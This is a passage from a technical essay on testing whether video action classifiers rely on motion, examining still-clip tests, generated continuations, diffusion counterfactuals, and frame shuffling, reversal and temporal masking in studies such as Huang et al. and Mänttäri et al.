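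Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend a version of this view in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and the bank will run the same model on the new application. They trained a simple model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by two methods. The first method altered features independently, even when that produced combinations no real applicant has. The second filled in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones. Setting the top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk much more with the method that allowed unrealistic combinations.

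Their other example gives the opposite result. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and tested which ranking recovered more of the 40. The ranking that accounted for correlations in the data did better, because it shared credit among related genes instead of giving it all to the ones the model happened to use. A biologist cares more about the genes than about one particular model. Chen and colleagues conclude that whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data depends on its purpose.

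However, an explanation that is true to the data is not much help in testing for motion. In another of their examples, body mass index received credit although the model did not use it, because it was correlated with features the model did use. Up-and-down movement is likewise correlated with a pull-up bar, so a method that shares credit this way could credit motion in a frame-averaging model, which cannot use motion.

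The loan example also favors the opposing view because its model is linear. Two linear models that agree on a varied enough set of training clips also agree on still clips, so a pair like A and B cannot arise. Neural networks that agree on the training clips may disagree on still clips.

Two recent definitions of faithfulness put the disagreement in exact terms. *Infidelity*, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets it out, is the average squared error that an attribution makes when it predicts the effect of altering the input:

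$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the model's score, $\phi$ lists the attributions, and $I$ is the change that the tester subtracts from the clip $x$. The tester chooses which changes to average over, and the formula doesn't require them to be familiar to the model. By contrast, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of changes closely enough (agreement) and if training covered changes of that kind (validity).

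The clip $(1,2)$ shows what the extra condition changes:

| Change to the clip (1, 2) | Result | Fall in A's score | Fall in B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the second frame slightly | (1, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Copy the first frame over the second | (1, 1) | 3 | 6 |
| Copy the second frame over the first | (2, 2) | 1 | 4 |

If the tester uses only the two still clips, attributions of −1 and 3 for the two frames have zero infidelity for A, and −4 and 6 have zero infidelity for B. But for the small change in the top row, B's attributions predict a fall of 2.4, twice the real one, while −1 and 3 predict it exactly for both models. So the attributions that correctly describe B's response to a frozen picture differ from those that correctly describe its response when the movement varies within its usual range.

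A still-frame test shows how a classifier would respond to a frozen camera feed, however rare still clips were in training. It can also show whether the classifier tells actions apart by their movement in ordinary videos, but only if training determined how the network responds to still clips. Hiley and colleagues were asking about ordinary videos, so their objection to their own method is fair, but "unfaithful" is too broad a word for the problem.

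Other work from 2026 also links a test's result to how the input is altered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as extrapolation rather than interpretation, and adds that keeping alterations realistic requires another model, which someone must then verify. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and the choice of class among the decisions that affect a test. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), changing how parts of an image were revealed raised the total response by about 80 per cent, but little of the increase counted as evidence for the class. A larger fall in score on a still clip therefore does not by itself show that a classifier relies more on motion.

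### How unfamiliar still clips are in practice

The example of A and B assumes that every training clip moves, but real videos can be mostly still. In the KTH recordings, which have a fixed camera and plain backgrounds, most small patches of the picture barely change, so a filter that covers three frames and a few pixels usually receives nearly still input. A still clip is unfamiliar because the whole picture is still at once, which affects the later layers more than the early ones. Its copied frames are also identical, whereas real frames of a motionless scene differ slightly because of camera noise and video compression.

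Still clips can enter the training data by accident. When the last piece of a video had fewer than 16 frames, Hiley and colleagues looped it to fill the clip. If only one frame was left over, the loop would be a still clip. Their own network may therefore have trained on a few still clips, although they object that such inputs are unfamiliar to it.

Some models have a closer connection to still images. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built a 3D CNN called I3D from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeated each flat filter $w$ along the time axis and divided by the number of copies. With three copies, the response to an unchanging patch $p$ is

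$$\left(\tfrac{w}{3}+\tfrac{w}{3}+\tfrac{w}{3}\right)\cdot p=w\cdot p,$$

which is the image classifier's own response. Carreira and Zisserman call a repeated image a "boring video" and require the new network to treat it as the old one treats the image. If a network pads the ends of the clip with blank frames, the filters there cover fewer copies and the match is no longer exact.

This match holds only for the starting weights. Training on Kinetics then changes the filters, with no incentive to preserve the match. The starting weights are still better than random ones, because I3D may retain some of an image classifier's behaviour where video training does not determine its response to a still clip. The C3D network in the 2020 paper instead started from weights trained on sports videos.

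V-JEPA 2's training data included still clips, so such inputs are not new to the model. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained this video transformer to predict the internal features of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. They included ImageNet photographs by turning each one into 16 identical frames. These photographs had a sampling weight of 0.25, so about a quarter of the training examples were still clips.

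Yet an input that is familiar to the main network can be unfamiliar to a later component. V-JEPA 2 does not name actions by itself, so Assran and colleagues freeze it and train a *readout*, a small classifier that takes its internal features and produces the class score. A readout trained only on moving clips has never received the features of a still one. Photographs also differ slightly from video frames, which often show a limb blurred in mid-movement.

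The newer V-JEPA 2.1 no longer repeats images. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) say in *V-JEPA 2.1* that repetition wasted computation and introduced an "incorrect representational bias", because the model processed images as static videos. They give images their own input layer and add a learned signal that marks each input as an image or a video. Accuracy on Something-Something stayed at 72.6 per cent after the change, so the bias had not visibly harmed action recognition.

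The new design makes testing harder. A still clip is no longer a familiar input to the video layer. A single frame is a familiar input to the image layer, but it takes a different route through the network, so a difference between its score and the moving clip's score could come from the missing motion or from the change of route.

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes another method, which repeats an image just enough times to fill one 3D filter and then pads with zeros. A full-length still clip differs from this input too. Still clips may therefore be unfamiliar input even for a model trained on images and videos, so a tester has to check how the images were fed in during training.

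There is also some evidence that a video model can handle images without such training. The original V-JEPA, pretrained on video, reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with a readout, according to *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024). The main network's features evidently held much information about photographs. But the readout was trained on labelled images, so the figure does not show how an action classifier without that training would handle them.

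### Checks a tester can run

One check is to measure how far still clips lie from ordinary ones inside the network. The tester records the activations $h$ of a late layer for many training clips, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and then calculates

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

for each still clip. This distance takes account of how much the activations normally vary in each direction. A large value alone proves little, because a network that encodes motion ought to represent a motionless clip differently. A better comparison is with real footage that hardly moves, such as someone holding a yoga pose in front of a fixed camera. If still clips lie much further out than that footage, the copying itself is probably responsible.

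Taufiq and colleagues train a separate classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs and leave those inputs out of the calculation. This works less well for still clips. A detector that uses pixels will flag every still clip because its frames are identical, but this doesn't show whether the video network is affected. If the detector rejects all of them, the test also has no still clips to compare.

A model's confidence on a still clip is hard to interpret. Low confidence may be appropriate, because a single frame of a man under a bar could come from several exercises. High confidence doesn't prove that the input is familiar, since Hase and colleagues found it easier to push a model's confidence towards 0 or 1 with unfamiliar inputs. The predicted labels can be more informative. If the network assigns still clips from dozens of unrelated actions to the same two or three classes, it is probably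 reacting to the stillness rather than to what the frames show.

Comparing training runs with different seeds comes closest to a direct test of Hase and colleagues' argument. The tester trains the same network several times, changing only the seed, and compares the runs' scores on ordinary test clips and on still clips. If the runs agree on the ordinary clips but vary widely on the still ones, training did not determine the response to still clips, just as it did not determine the choice between A and B. The variation also gives a rough margin of error for motion's share.

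Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because runs with the same design and the same ImageNet starting weights share a model prior and could all be wrong in the same way. Varying the starting weights or the design as well makes accidental agreement less likely. Disagreement can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues note that equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions because their internal mechanisms differ, so two runs may have learned to use different evidence. If the runs agree on real footage that barely moves and disagree only on exact copies of a frame, differences in what they learned about motion are an unlikely cause.

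## How much of the accuracy lost on still clips is due to missing motion

When Huang and colleagues replaced each 16-frame clip from UCF-101 with copies of a single frame, C3D's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 per cent. On Kinetics it fell from 47 to 31 per cent. These losses overstate the value of motion to the network, because after two repairs to the test, only 6 points of the loss remained on UCF-101 and 5 on Kinetics. Neither repair changes C3D's weights or uses the motion of the clip under test.

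The repairs address the two causes from the first section other than missing motion: a still clip is unfamiliar input, and the frames it leaves out may have shown the action. Huang and colleagues scored single clips instead of whole videos so that averaging over clips would not obscure the result.

### Turning one frame into a moving clip

To deal with the unfamiliarity of still clips, Huang and colleagues trained a second network, the *temporal generator*, to produce a 16-frame clip from one frame. They then gave C3D this clip instead of the still one. For a frame of someone juggling, the generated clip has movement around the hands and upper body but does not reproduce the real throw.

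During training, the generator receives one frame of a real clip $x$. C3D then processes both the real clip and the generated one, and the training reduces the distance between the two sets of activations at several layers. A common way to write such a loss is

$$L(G)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\,\big\lVert h_l(G(x_t))-h_l(x)\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $G(x_t)$ is the clip generated from frame $x_t$, $h_l$ gives C3D's activations at layer $l$, and $N_l$ is the number of activations in that layer.

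Matching activations is easier than predicting the missing frames pixel by pixel, and Huang and colleagues argue that it is enough. In a separate experiment, they built a video from scratch to match the activations in C3D's last pooling layer. The video kept the scene but had no visible motion, so they infer that the network has lost visible motion by that layer. This inference is weak, because the layer could encode motion in a form that the reconstruction method fails to recover. But their argument for matching activations was supported in practice, since a generator trained that way recovered clearly more of the lost accuracy than one trained to match pixels.

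The generator never receives a class label, which is why Huang and colleagues call it "class-agnostic". If it had been trained to make C3D output the right label, it could have learned to add whatever pattern produces that label, and the accuracy would reveal little about the original frame. They also tested the UCF-101 network with a generator trained on Kinetics and found no significant difference.

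### Choosing the frame

The repair for a badly chosen frame is to try many frames and keep one. For each candidate, the *maximum-response selector* generates a clip, runs C3D on it and records the highest probability that C3D gives to any class. It then keeps the candidate with the highest value:

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_t\ \max_c\ p_c\big(G(x_t)\big).$$

The selector has no access to the correct class, so it may keep a frame for which C3D predicts the wrong class with high confidence. Like frame averaging, it also ignores the order of the frames, because it computes each candidate's value separately.

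Huang and colleagues also ran the test keeping two, four or eight frames. There are 1,820 ways to choose four frames out of 16, so they tried only 48 evenly sampled selections.

They also report an *oracle* selector, which looks up the correct label and counts a clip as correct if C3D predicts that label from any candidate. They call this a cheat and use it only to show the most that selection could achieve.

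### The remaining 6 and 5 points

The table gives accuracies in per cent and differences in percentage points. The rows do not add up exactly, presumably because of rounding.

| | UCF-101 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 79 | 47 |
| Still clip | 54 | 31 |
| Reported loss | 25 | 15 |
| Recovered by the generator | about 16 | about 6 |
| Recovered by the selector | 4 | 4 |
| Remaining loss | 6 | 5 |

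On this accounting, the clip's own motion explains at most about a quarter of the accuracy loss on UCF-101 and a third on Kinetics. How much of the loss each repair appears to recover depends partly on their order, because Huang and colleagues added the selector after the generator and do not report the selector's results with still clips alone.

Accuracy depended on motion much more for some actions than for others. For about 40 per cent of the classes in UCF-101 and 35 per cent in Kinetics, accuracy with one frame came within a percentage point of the original. Recognising dog walking and paintball depended least on the clip's own motion. Recognising push-ups in UCF-101 and juggling in Kinetics depended on it most, even though the repairs had already raised their accuracy by 25 and 17 points. The exact percentages for single classes are somewhat uncertain, because UCF-101 has only about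 130 videos per class and the test uses only some of them.

With four frames kept and both repairs in place, accuracy was comparable to that on the original clips. Huang and colleagues suggest that a longer clip may help C3D mainly by offering better frames. However, four frames in their original order still contain a good deal of motion, so the result shows only that C3D can do without fine movement between neighbouring frames.

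### Guessed motion is still motion

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of the 16 points that the generator recovered on UCF-101 to unfamiliar input, but some of that loss may be due to missing motion. A generated clip looks more like C3D's training data than a still clip does, and it also contains movement that may be right for the action. If the generator makes a man on the floor move up and down, C3D may recognize push-ups from that movement.

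Suppose a model classifies whether a hand moves a cup left or right. It relies entirely on the direction of movement and is right on all 100 test clips. The hand pushes the cup away from itself in 90 of the clips and pulls it back in 10. Still clips show no direction of movement, so the model is right on about half of them. Now suppose a generator has learned from other videos that hands usually push, and it makes every cup move away from the hand. The model is right on 90 of the generated clips.

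The model in this example uses only motion. Its accuracy falls by 50 points on still clips, and the generator recovers 40 of them. By the reasoning of Huang and colleagues, motion would account for at most the remaining 10 points and unfamiliarity for the other 40. Those 10 points actually measure how often the real movement differs from the one that the frame suggests.

The 6 points on UCF-101 are likewise an estimate of how much the clip's own motion adds to C3D's accuracy beyond the motion that one could guess from a frame. A small loss does not establish that C3D ignores motion, because the network may have used the generated motion in the same way as it uses real motion. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, for the classes with almost no remaining loss, C3D "did not learn to use motion".

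For some classes their conclusion is still reasonable. The generated clips of dog walking and paintball look much like the still image, so C3D could evidently recognize those actions with little visible movement. Measuring the movement in every generated clip would help. If a class loses no accuracy on nearly motionless clips, that is good evidence that the classifier relies on appearance for that class, but it is very weak evidence if accuracy holds up only when the generator adds vigorous movement.

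One could also separate the effect of unfamiliar input from that of guessed motion by giving C3D a single frame with motion unrelated to the action, such as a slight camera shake. If that recovered most of the 16 points, the loss would likely be due to the stillness of the input. Huang and colleagues do not report such a control.

### How class information can enter without labels

The generator never receives a label, but C3D was trained with labels, so its activations differ between classes, especially in the later layers. The generator therefore learns to predict, from one frame, activations that already contain much of the information in the label.

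If the loss uses squared distances, as in the formula above, the best possible prediction is the average of the activations over all clips that could contain the frame. That average is a mixture over classes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_l(x)\mid x_t\big]=\sum_c P(c\mid x_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[h_l(x)\mid x_t,c\big].$$

If 80 per cent of the training clips with a similar frame show push-ups, push-up activations make up 80 per cent of the target. A real generator can only approximate this target, because it has to produce the activations through pixels. But its training pushes it towards inferring the likely class and producing a clip that C3D will process as that class.

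This class information comes from the frame, so it still counts as static evidence, but C3D may not have been able to extract it. The generator is a trained network that adds learned information about how people and objects move, and the repaired test measures the accuracy of the generator and C3D together. *Im2Flow* (Gao, Xiong and Grauman, 2017) shows how useful such information can be. Gao and colleagues trained a network to predict optical flow from a single image, then gave an action classifier both the image and the predicted flow. The classifier was more accurate on photographs than with the image alone, even when the videos used to learn about motion did not contain the same actions. Action labels had a small part in training the main version of the flow predictor, but they report that most of the benefit remained without the labels.

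A generator could also add patterns that affect C3D without resembling motion. Image classifiers can change their output in response to pixel changes too small for people to notice, and a loss based on C3D's activations does not penalize such patterns. Replacing UCF-101 with Kinetics also worked, which makes it unlikely that the generator had memorized clips from the UCF-101 training set. This result is weaker evidence about whether the generator relied on class information more generally, since the two datasets share actions such as juggling and dog walking.

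A better check would be to test the generated clips on a video classifier that wasn't used to train the generator. If the generated clips also give that classifier higher accuracy than still clips do, the added movement is probably realistic enough to be useful in general. If they help only C3D, the generator has probably learned something specific to C3D.

### Whether choosing the most confident frame is fair

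The selector gives the single-frame input many chances to be classified correctly, while the original clip gets one. Some advantage is justified, because C3D receives all 16 frames of the original and may well use the best one. In Kinetics clips of ice skating and sled-dog racing, the selector avoided frames in which the scene was empty, as Huang and colleagues intended.

The UCF-101 examples are harder to explain that way. The classes that gained most include jumping jacks and lunges, where the frames within a clip look much alike. Perhaps certain poses lead the generator to produce more typical movement, or perhaps the selector benefits from several tries. A fair comparison would give the original videos several tries as well, such as by starting the clip at slightly different moments and keeping C3D's most confident answer. If this also raised accuracy by about 4 points, the gain from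 selection would be weak evidence of missing key frames.

The oracle results show how much repeated attempts can distort the comparison. With one frame per clip, the oracle's accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than with the original clips. Huang and colleagues saw nothing distinctive in the frames it chose. They suggest a possible link with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that mislead a network.

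Chance may explain part of the result. If each of 16 candidates independently had a 5 per cent chance of producing the correct label, the probability of at least one success would be

$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 0.56.$$

Frames from the same clip are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller. But the oracle counts a lucky success as fully as a well-founded one. Luck affects the maximum-response selector much less, because it chooses without using the label and its confident mistakes count against it.

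The oracle result also casts doubt on calling the remaining loss an *upper bound* on the effect of motion. Huang and colleagues call it that because a better generator or selector could only reduce the loss further. This holds if the generator and selector only restore accuracy that C3D lost on still clips. If they can also add accuracy that C3D never had, they may hide part of the contribution of motion. Taken as an upper bound, the oracle result on Kinetics would mean that motion contributes at most −11 points, which is implausible. If the generator and selector together added 3 points of their own on UCF-101, the clip's own motion could contribute 9 points instead of 6.

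A clip-by-clip comparison would show some of this. If C3D correctly labels 79 per cent of the original clips and 73 per cent of the repaired ones, the clips it gets right in each case may be nearly the same or quite different. For example, it might label 12 per cent of clips correctly only with their real motion and another 6 per cent only after the repairs. Accuracy would then differ by 6 points, even though 12 per cent of clips depended on the real motion.

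Some later work avoids giving a model unfamiliar input by starting with models built for single images. *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding* (Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues, 2022) uses image-language models to estimate how well image-level understanding can do on tasks that combine video and text. A strong result shows that image-level understanding is enough to do well on the task, whereas Huang and colleagues were testing a particular model.

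### Counterfactual clips from diffusion models

Video generators have improved greatly since 2018. Most are now *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. In 2025 researchers began to use them for *counterfactual explanations* of video classifiers. A counterfactual explanation is an input altered so that the classifier gives it a different label, ideally through a small change that a person can understand.

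Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, keep the original first frame and search for a different continuation. The frame, a text prompt and a block of starting noise fully determine the video their generator produces. They fix the frame and the prompt and vary only the noise. The prompt is the same for every class ("This is a synthetic video" in one experiment), because if it named the target class, the explanation would partly reflect how the generator depicts the action.

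The search first adjusts the noise until the generator roughly reproduces the original clip. It then adjusts the noise further until the classifier gives the target label, with a penalty for changing the colour statistics of the frames. When the method turned a salute into a cheer without the first stage, the generated person stepped to the right before raising both arms. With that stage, the person raised both arms on the spot. The number of steps in the first stage needs hand-tuning for some classes, and Wang and colleagues skip the stage for the moving shapes, one of the three datasets.

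Those moving shapes are the clearest test of motion. Each video shows one object moving up, down, left or right from an arbitrary position, and the direction is the label. Starting from the same first frame, the method generated videos that the classifier labelled with each of the other directions, and the object visibly moved in the new direction. This is good evidence that the generator can alter motion, though the last frame also contains some static evidence of direction, because an object that has moved right will on average end up further right.

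In the most interesting result on real actions, the method searched for clips that a classifier would label as "kicking" and produced clips of a person stepping backwards, with nobody kicking. Many kicking videos in the training data show two people, one of whom retreats from the kick, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifier had mistaken the retreat for the action. A still-frame test would have been very unlikely to reveal this. However, Wang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the generator on the same training videos, so it may also have learned to produce retreats. Testing the classifier on real footage of people stepping backwards would help show whether it makes this mistake.

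*LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) holds less fixed. It encodes the whole clip, adds noise, and uses the classifier's gradients to steer each denoising step towards the target label. The prompts can name the target class, although the method worked about as well with an empty prompt. A refinement step then runs the same process without the classifier, compares the two results, and restores the original pixels where they barely differ.

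Both teams report the share of clips that receive the target label and several measures of visual quality. SSIM compares matching frames, and a score of 1 means they are identical. FVD compares the features that the video network I3D computes for two sets of clips, and a lower value means the sets are more similar.

| | Clips with the target label | SSIM | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, moving shapes | 97% | 0.95 | 250 |
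| Wang and colleagues, faces | 99% | 0.81 | 275 |
| Varshney and colleagues, faces | 100% | 0.83 | 28 |
| Varshney and colleagues, faces, refined | 79% | 0.95 | 20 |

The two methods can't be ranked from these rows because the face datasets, classifiers and generators differ. The scores are also a poor guide to realism. On the faces, Wang and colleagues compared their method with an attack that makes small, noisy pixel changes. The attack scored best on every measure, with an SSIM of 0.99 and an FVD of 0.53, because it left the clips almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues accept that the existing measures are inadequate. FVD also depends on what I3D responds to, so if I3D relies mostly on appearance, FVD will do little to penalize implausible movement.

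The fall from 100 to 79 per cent after refinement matters more than the improved quality scores. For about a fifth of the faces, the new label disappeared when the method restored the pixels that had changed only slightly, so the visible change of expression was not enough by itself to produce it. Copying pixels back may create small artefacts of its own, but the result suggests that part of the effect came from faint changes spread across the picture.

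Varshney and colleagues found a related problem on a later version of Something-Something. They tried to change "bending something so that it deforms" to "bending something until it breaks", and "pouring something into something" to pouring until it overflows. The classifier often gave the new label with high confidence even though the video showed no clear break or spill. They suggest that the classifier may rely on background cues or biases in the dataset. Alternatively, the steering may have produced something close to an adversarial example. They give only selected examples for this dataset, with no success rate.

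Such a method can affect the result even when it isn't asked to change the clip. When Varshney and colleagues only encoded and decoded real heart ultrasound clips, a model that estimates heart function became less accurate, because the encoder had removed fine detail that the model used. Anyone who compares a generated clip with an original should therefore pass the original through the same encoder and decoder first.

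None of these results gives a new estimate for the 6 and 5 points. A counterfactual search finds one change that is enough to alter a label, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated how much accuracy remains across a dataset when the real motion is missing. Appearance can also change even when the first frame is held fixed, because later frames can contain new poses. In the kicking example, the classifier may have responded to the backward movement or to the posture of someone leaning away. *TRANSPORTER* (2025) instead uses generated video to depict what a vision-language model's output scores correspond to.

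A diffusion model could still improve on the generator of Huang and colleagues, which produces only one continuation for each frame. A tester could generate many continuations from the same frame, without steering by the classifier, and compare the classifier's scores. In the cup example, some continuations would show a push and others a pull, and the classifier's answer would change with the direction. That would show that the classifier depends on what happens after the first frame, even if its average accuracy hardly fell. The test should also be much faster than the search by Wang and colleagues, which takes about two hours for a four-second video. The tester would still have to make sure that the continuations did not also differ in static evidence.

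## Shuffling, reversing, masking and partly holding a clip

A still clip loses all change between frames and, for a 16-frame model, fifteen of the original frames. Huang and colleagues use a generator to try to restore what was lost. Other alterations lose less. Shuffling, for example, keeps every frame and changes only the order. But each alteration also adds something that was not in the original clip, which may itself lower a model's score.

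| Alteration | Removes | Keeps | Adds as an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one frame (still clip) | All change, and the static evidence in the other frames | The content of one frame | Complete stillness and identical frames |
| Shuffle | Frame order and smooth movement | Every frame | Jumps between distant moments, which amount to fast random motion |
| Reverse | The direction of time | Every frame, its neighbours and the amount of movement | Events running backwards, which can be evidence for the opposite action |
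| Hold part of the clip | Change within the held stretch, and most of its frames | Everything outside the stretch | A pause followed by a jump |
| Blank some frames | The content of those frames | The other frames, in their places | Flat pictures and sudden flashes |

The two-frame model from earlier has the score $(x_1+x_2)+2(x_2-x_1)$, so the clip $(1,2)$ scores 5, of which motion contributes 2. Reversing the clip to $(2,1)$ lowers the score to 1. This drop of 4 is twice the contribution of motion because reversal changes the motion term from 2 to −2 instead of setting it to zero.

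If the model's second term were $2|x_2-x_1|$, which measures the amount of movement but not its direction, reversing the clip would leave the score at 5, and a tester might wrongly conclude that motion didn't matter. Blanking the first frame by setting it to 0 raises the original model's score from 5 to 6, because the jump from blank to picture counts as strong motion.

### Shuffled frames still move

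Sevilla-Lara and colleagues showed human viewers shuffled frames rather than a single frame so that the viewers would still have all the static evidence. But they found shuffled video uncomfortable to watch, even when they slowed it down. Shuffling replaces the real motion with random motion, and viewers still try to connect each frame to the next. The researchers therefore showed the frames alternately in the left and right halves of the screen, keeping the other half black. The result looked something like a slide show, with no apparent movement.

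Without motion, people confused playing cards with shuffling them, and their accuracy on that class fell by 67 percentage points. They also confused sneezing with yawning and nose-blowing, and their accuracy on sneezing fell by 47 points.

Testers normally shuffle the frames without any such precaution, so the network's filters compare frames that were not adjacent in the original clip. If an object moves at a steady speed through a clip of $T$ frames, the average jump between neighbouring frames after shuffling is $(T+1)/3$ times the original step, or about 5.7 times for 16 frames. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the lost order or from the sudden jumps. If accuracy holds up, the result is easier to interpret, because the model evidently needed neither the order nor the smooth movement to reach that accuracy.

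Sevilla-Lara and colleagues also tested networks on shuffled clips. A network trained on the 50 classes that people needed frame order to recognize lost much more accuracy than one trained on 50 classes that people could recognize without it. Shuffling created jumps between frames in both cases, so the jumps are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The first network had probably learned to use order because its labels required it.

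### Playing the clip backwards

Reversing a clip avoids the jumps that shuffling creates, because every frame keeps its neighbours. The movement stays smooth, so a reversed clip is usually closer to ordinary video than a shuffled one.

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting video features*, tested two kinds of network on reversed versions of all the validation clips from Something-Something and KTH. One was I3D, the 3D CNN described earlier, but trained from scratch instead of starting from an image classifier. The other was a *convolutional LSTM*, which processes the frames in order and updates an internal summary after each one. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed clips and false alarms.

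| | Something-Something | Reversed | KTH | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional LSTM | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

A model that averages its frames would have lost no accuracy, so both networks clearly use frame order on Something-Something. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because reversing a clip can change its correct label. A reversed clip of someone moving a cup up looks much like someone moving it down, so a network that labels it "moving something down" has handled the motion correctly, but the test counts the answer as wrong. One could distinguish this from a real failure by counting how often the network gives the opposite label. If it usually does, the low score reflects correct recognition of direction. If its answers are spread over unrelated classes, the reversed motion has probably disrupted its recognition of the action.

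Mänttäri and colleagues attribute the small fall on KTH to distinctive spatial features in its six classes. That may be right, but a network that relied entirely on the rhythm and speed of the limbs could also keep most of its score. Waving, clapping and boxing look much the same played forwards or backwards, and a person walking backwards still looks more like someone walking than like someone boxing. Reversal is therefore a weak test of whether a network uses motion on KTH.

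### Searching for the frames that matter

Mänttäri and colleagues also developed a way to find the part of a clip that a network depends on most. They give each frame a number $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and together these numbers form a *temporal mask*. The mask controls how much of each frame to replace with the one before it:

$$x'_t=(1-m_t)\,x_t+m_t\,x'_{t-1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the original frame, $x'_t$ is the altered one, and the first frame never changes. This is their "freeze" operation, which repeats the previous altered frame wherever the mask is 1. If the mask is on at frames 3, 4 and 5 of an eight-frame clip, the result is 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 7, 8. Their reverse operation plays each masked stretch backwards, giving 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 6, 7, 8. It treats every mask value above 0.1 as fully on.

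Gradient descent then searches for a short mask that lowers the class score as far as possible. With the smoothness penalty written out, the loss is

$$L(m)=\lambda_1\sum_t m_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|m_{t+1}-m_t|^{\beta}+F_c(x'),$$

where $F_c(x')$ is the network's score for class $c$ on the altered clip. The first term penalises long masks and the second penalises masks that switch on and off repeatedly. The search starts with a mask in the middle of the clip and runs for 300 steps.

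For Something-Something they set $\lambda_1=0.01$, $\lambda_2=0.02$ and $\beta=3$. Holding one more frame therefore adds a penalty of 0.01, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the class score by more than that. In one clip of a camera turning downwards, the convolutional LSTM started with a score of 0.158. Holding all 15 later frames would add a penalty of 0.15, so even if the mask removed the whole score, the reduction would barely exceed the penalty. The length of a mask depends on this trade-off as well as on the network.

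Because the second term raises each change in the mask to the third power, switching from 0 to 1 in four equal steps incurs only a sixteenth of the 0.02 penalty for a single step. The search therefore tends to produce masks with soft edges, and wherever $m_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the altered frame is a blend of different moments. A moving hand would appear twice, each time half transparent. Ordinary footage rarely looks like this, so part of the fall in score may come from the blending.

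On 1,575 clips from 11 Something-Something classes, the masks averaged 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the convolutional LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D responds to shorter, more specific events. In a clip of two objects passing each other, for instance, its mask covers only the frames where they first pass. But an optimiser that selects the most damaging frames to hold will also select places where the resulting pause and jump do the most damage. I3D's masks might be shorter because a brief interruption disrupts its predictions more easily. Applying masks of the same length at random positions would help to separate the two explanations, since random masks also produce pauses and jumps.

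They then compared the damage from holding the masked frames with the damage from reversing them. Three clips with I3D illustrate how the two can differ:

| Clip | Original score | Masked frames held | Masked frames reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handclapping | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.999 |
| Moving something up | 0.804 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Turning the camera upwards | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Clapping is nearly symmetrical in time, as Mänttäri and colleagues point out, so reversing a stretch of it changes little. The result for the lifting clip is harder to explain, because up and down are different labels. A likely reason is that reversing only the middle of a lift changes the direction of movement there but still leaves the object low at the start and high at the end.

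Sevilla-Lara and colleagues list turning the camera upwards among the classes that people recognised about as well from shuffled frames as from ordered ones, perhaps because the frames show more and more ceiling. Yet reversing the camera clip reduced I3D's score to zero. A network can evidently depend on direction in a clip whose class people can recognise without it.

On average, holding did more damage than reversing, especially for I3D. The illustrations suggest that the search used the hold operation. If so, it selected frames based on how much damage holding them would do, which would explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would run a separate search for each operation.

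### Several frames without their order

Changing the input in two ways can test separately whether a model needs several frames and whether it needs them in order. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* with large networks trained on video without action labels. The networks included the V-JEPA models from earlier; two versions of VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a video; and LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video. They kept each network frozen and trained readouts to judge whether the events in a clip were physically possible.

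The simplest readout was linear. A second, a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), had more layers but still used an average of the network's features over the whole clip. The most powerful, an *attentive* readout, took the features from different places and moments separately and learned how to combine them. After training, Punzo and colleagues tested the readouts on shuffled clips and on still clips made from a randomly chosen frame.

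One of the two tests was IntPhys2, a set of artificial scenes. Each scene comes as four clips, two possible and two impossible. A readout gets credit for a scene only if it scores both possible clips higher than both impossible ones.

The attentive readout on V-JEPA 2.1 got 60.8 per cent of the scenes right. Shuffling the frames changed this by 0.00 points, while still clips lowered it by 45.1. The readout therefore needed more than one frame but did not need the frames in order. Some violations of physics are visible in any frame order, such as an object changing colour because it is red in some frames and blue in others. The definition of dynamic evidence in the first section covers both the order of frames and the differences between them, and a test that removes only one of these can miss the other entirely.

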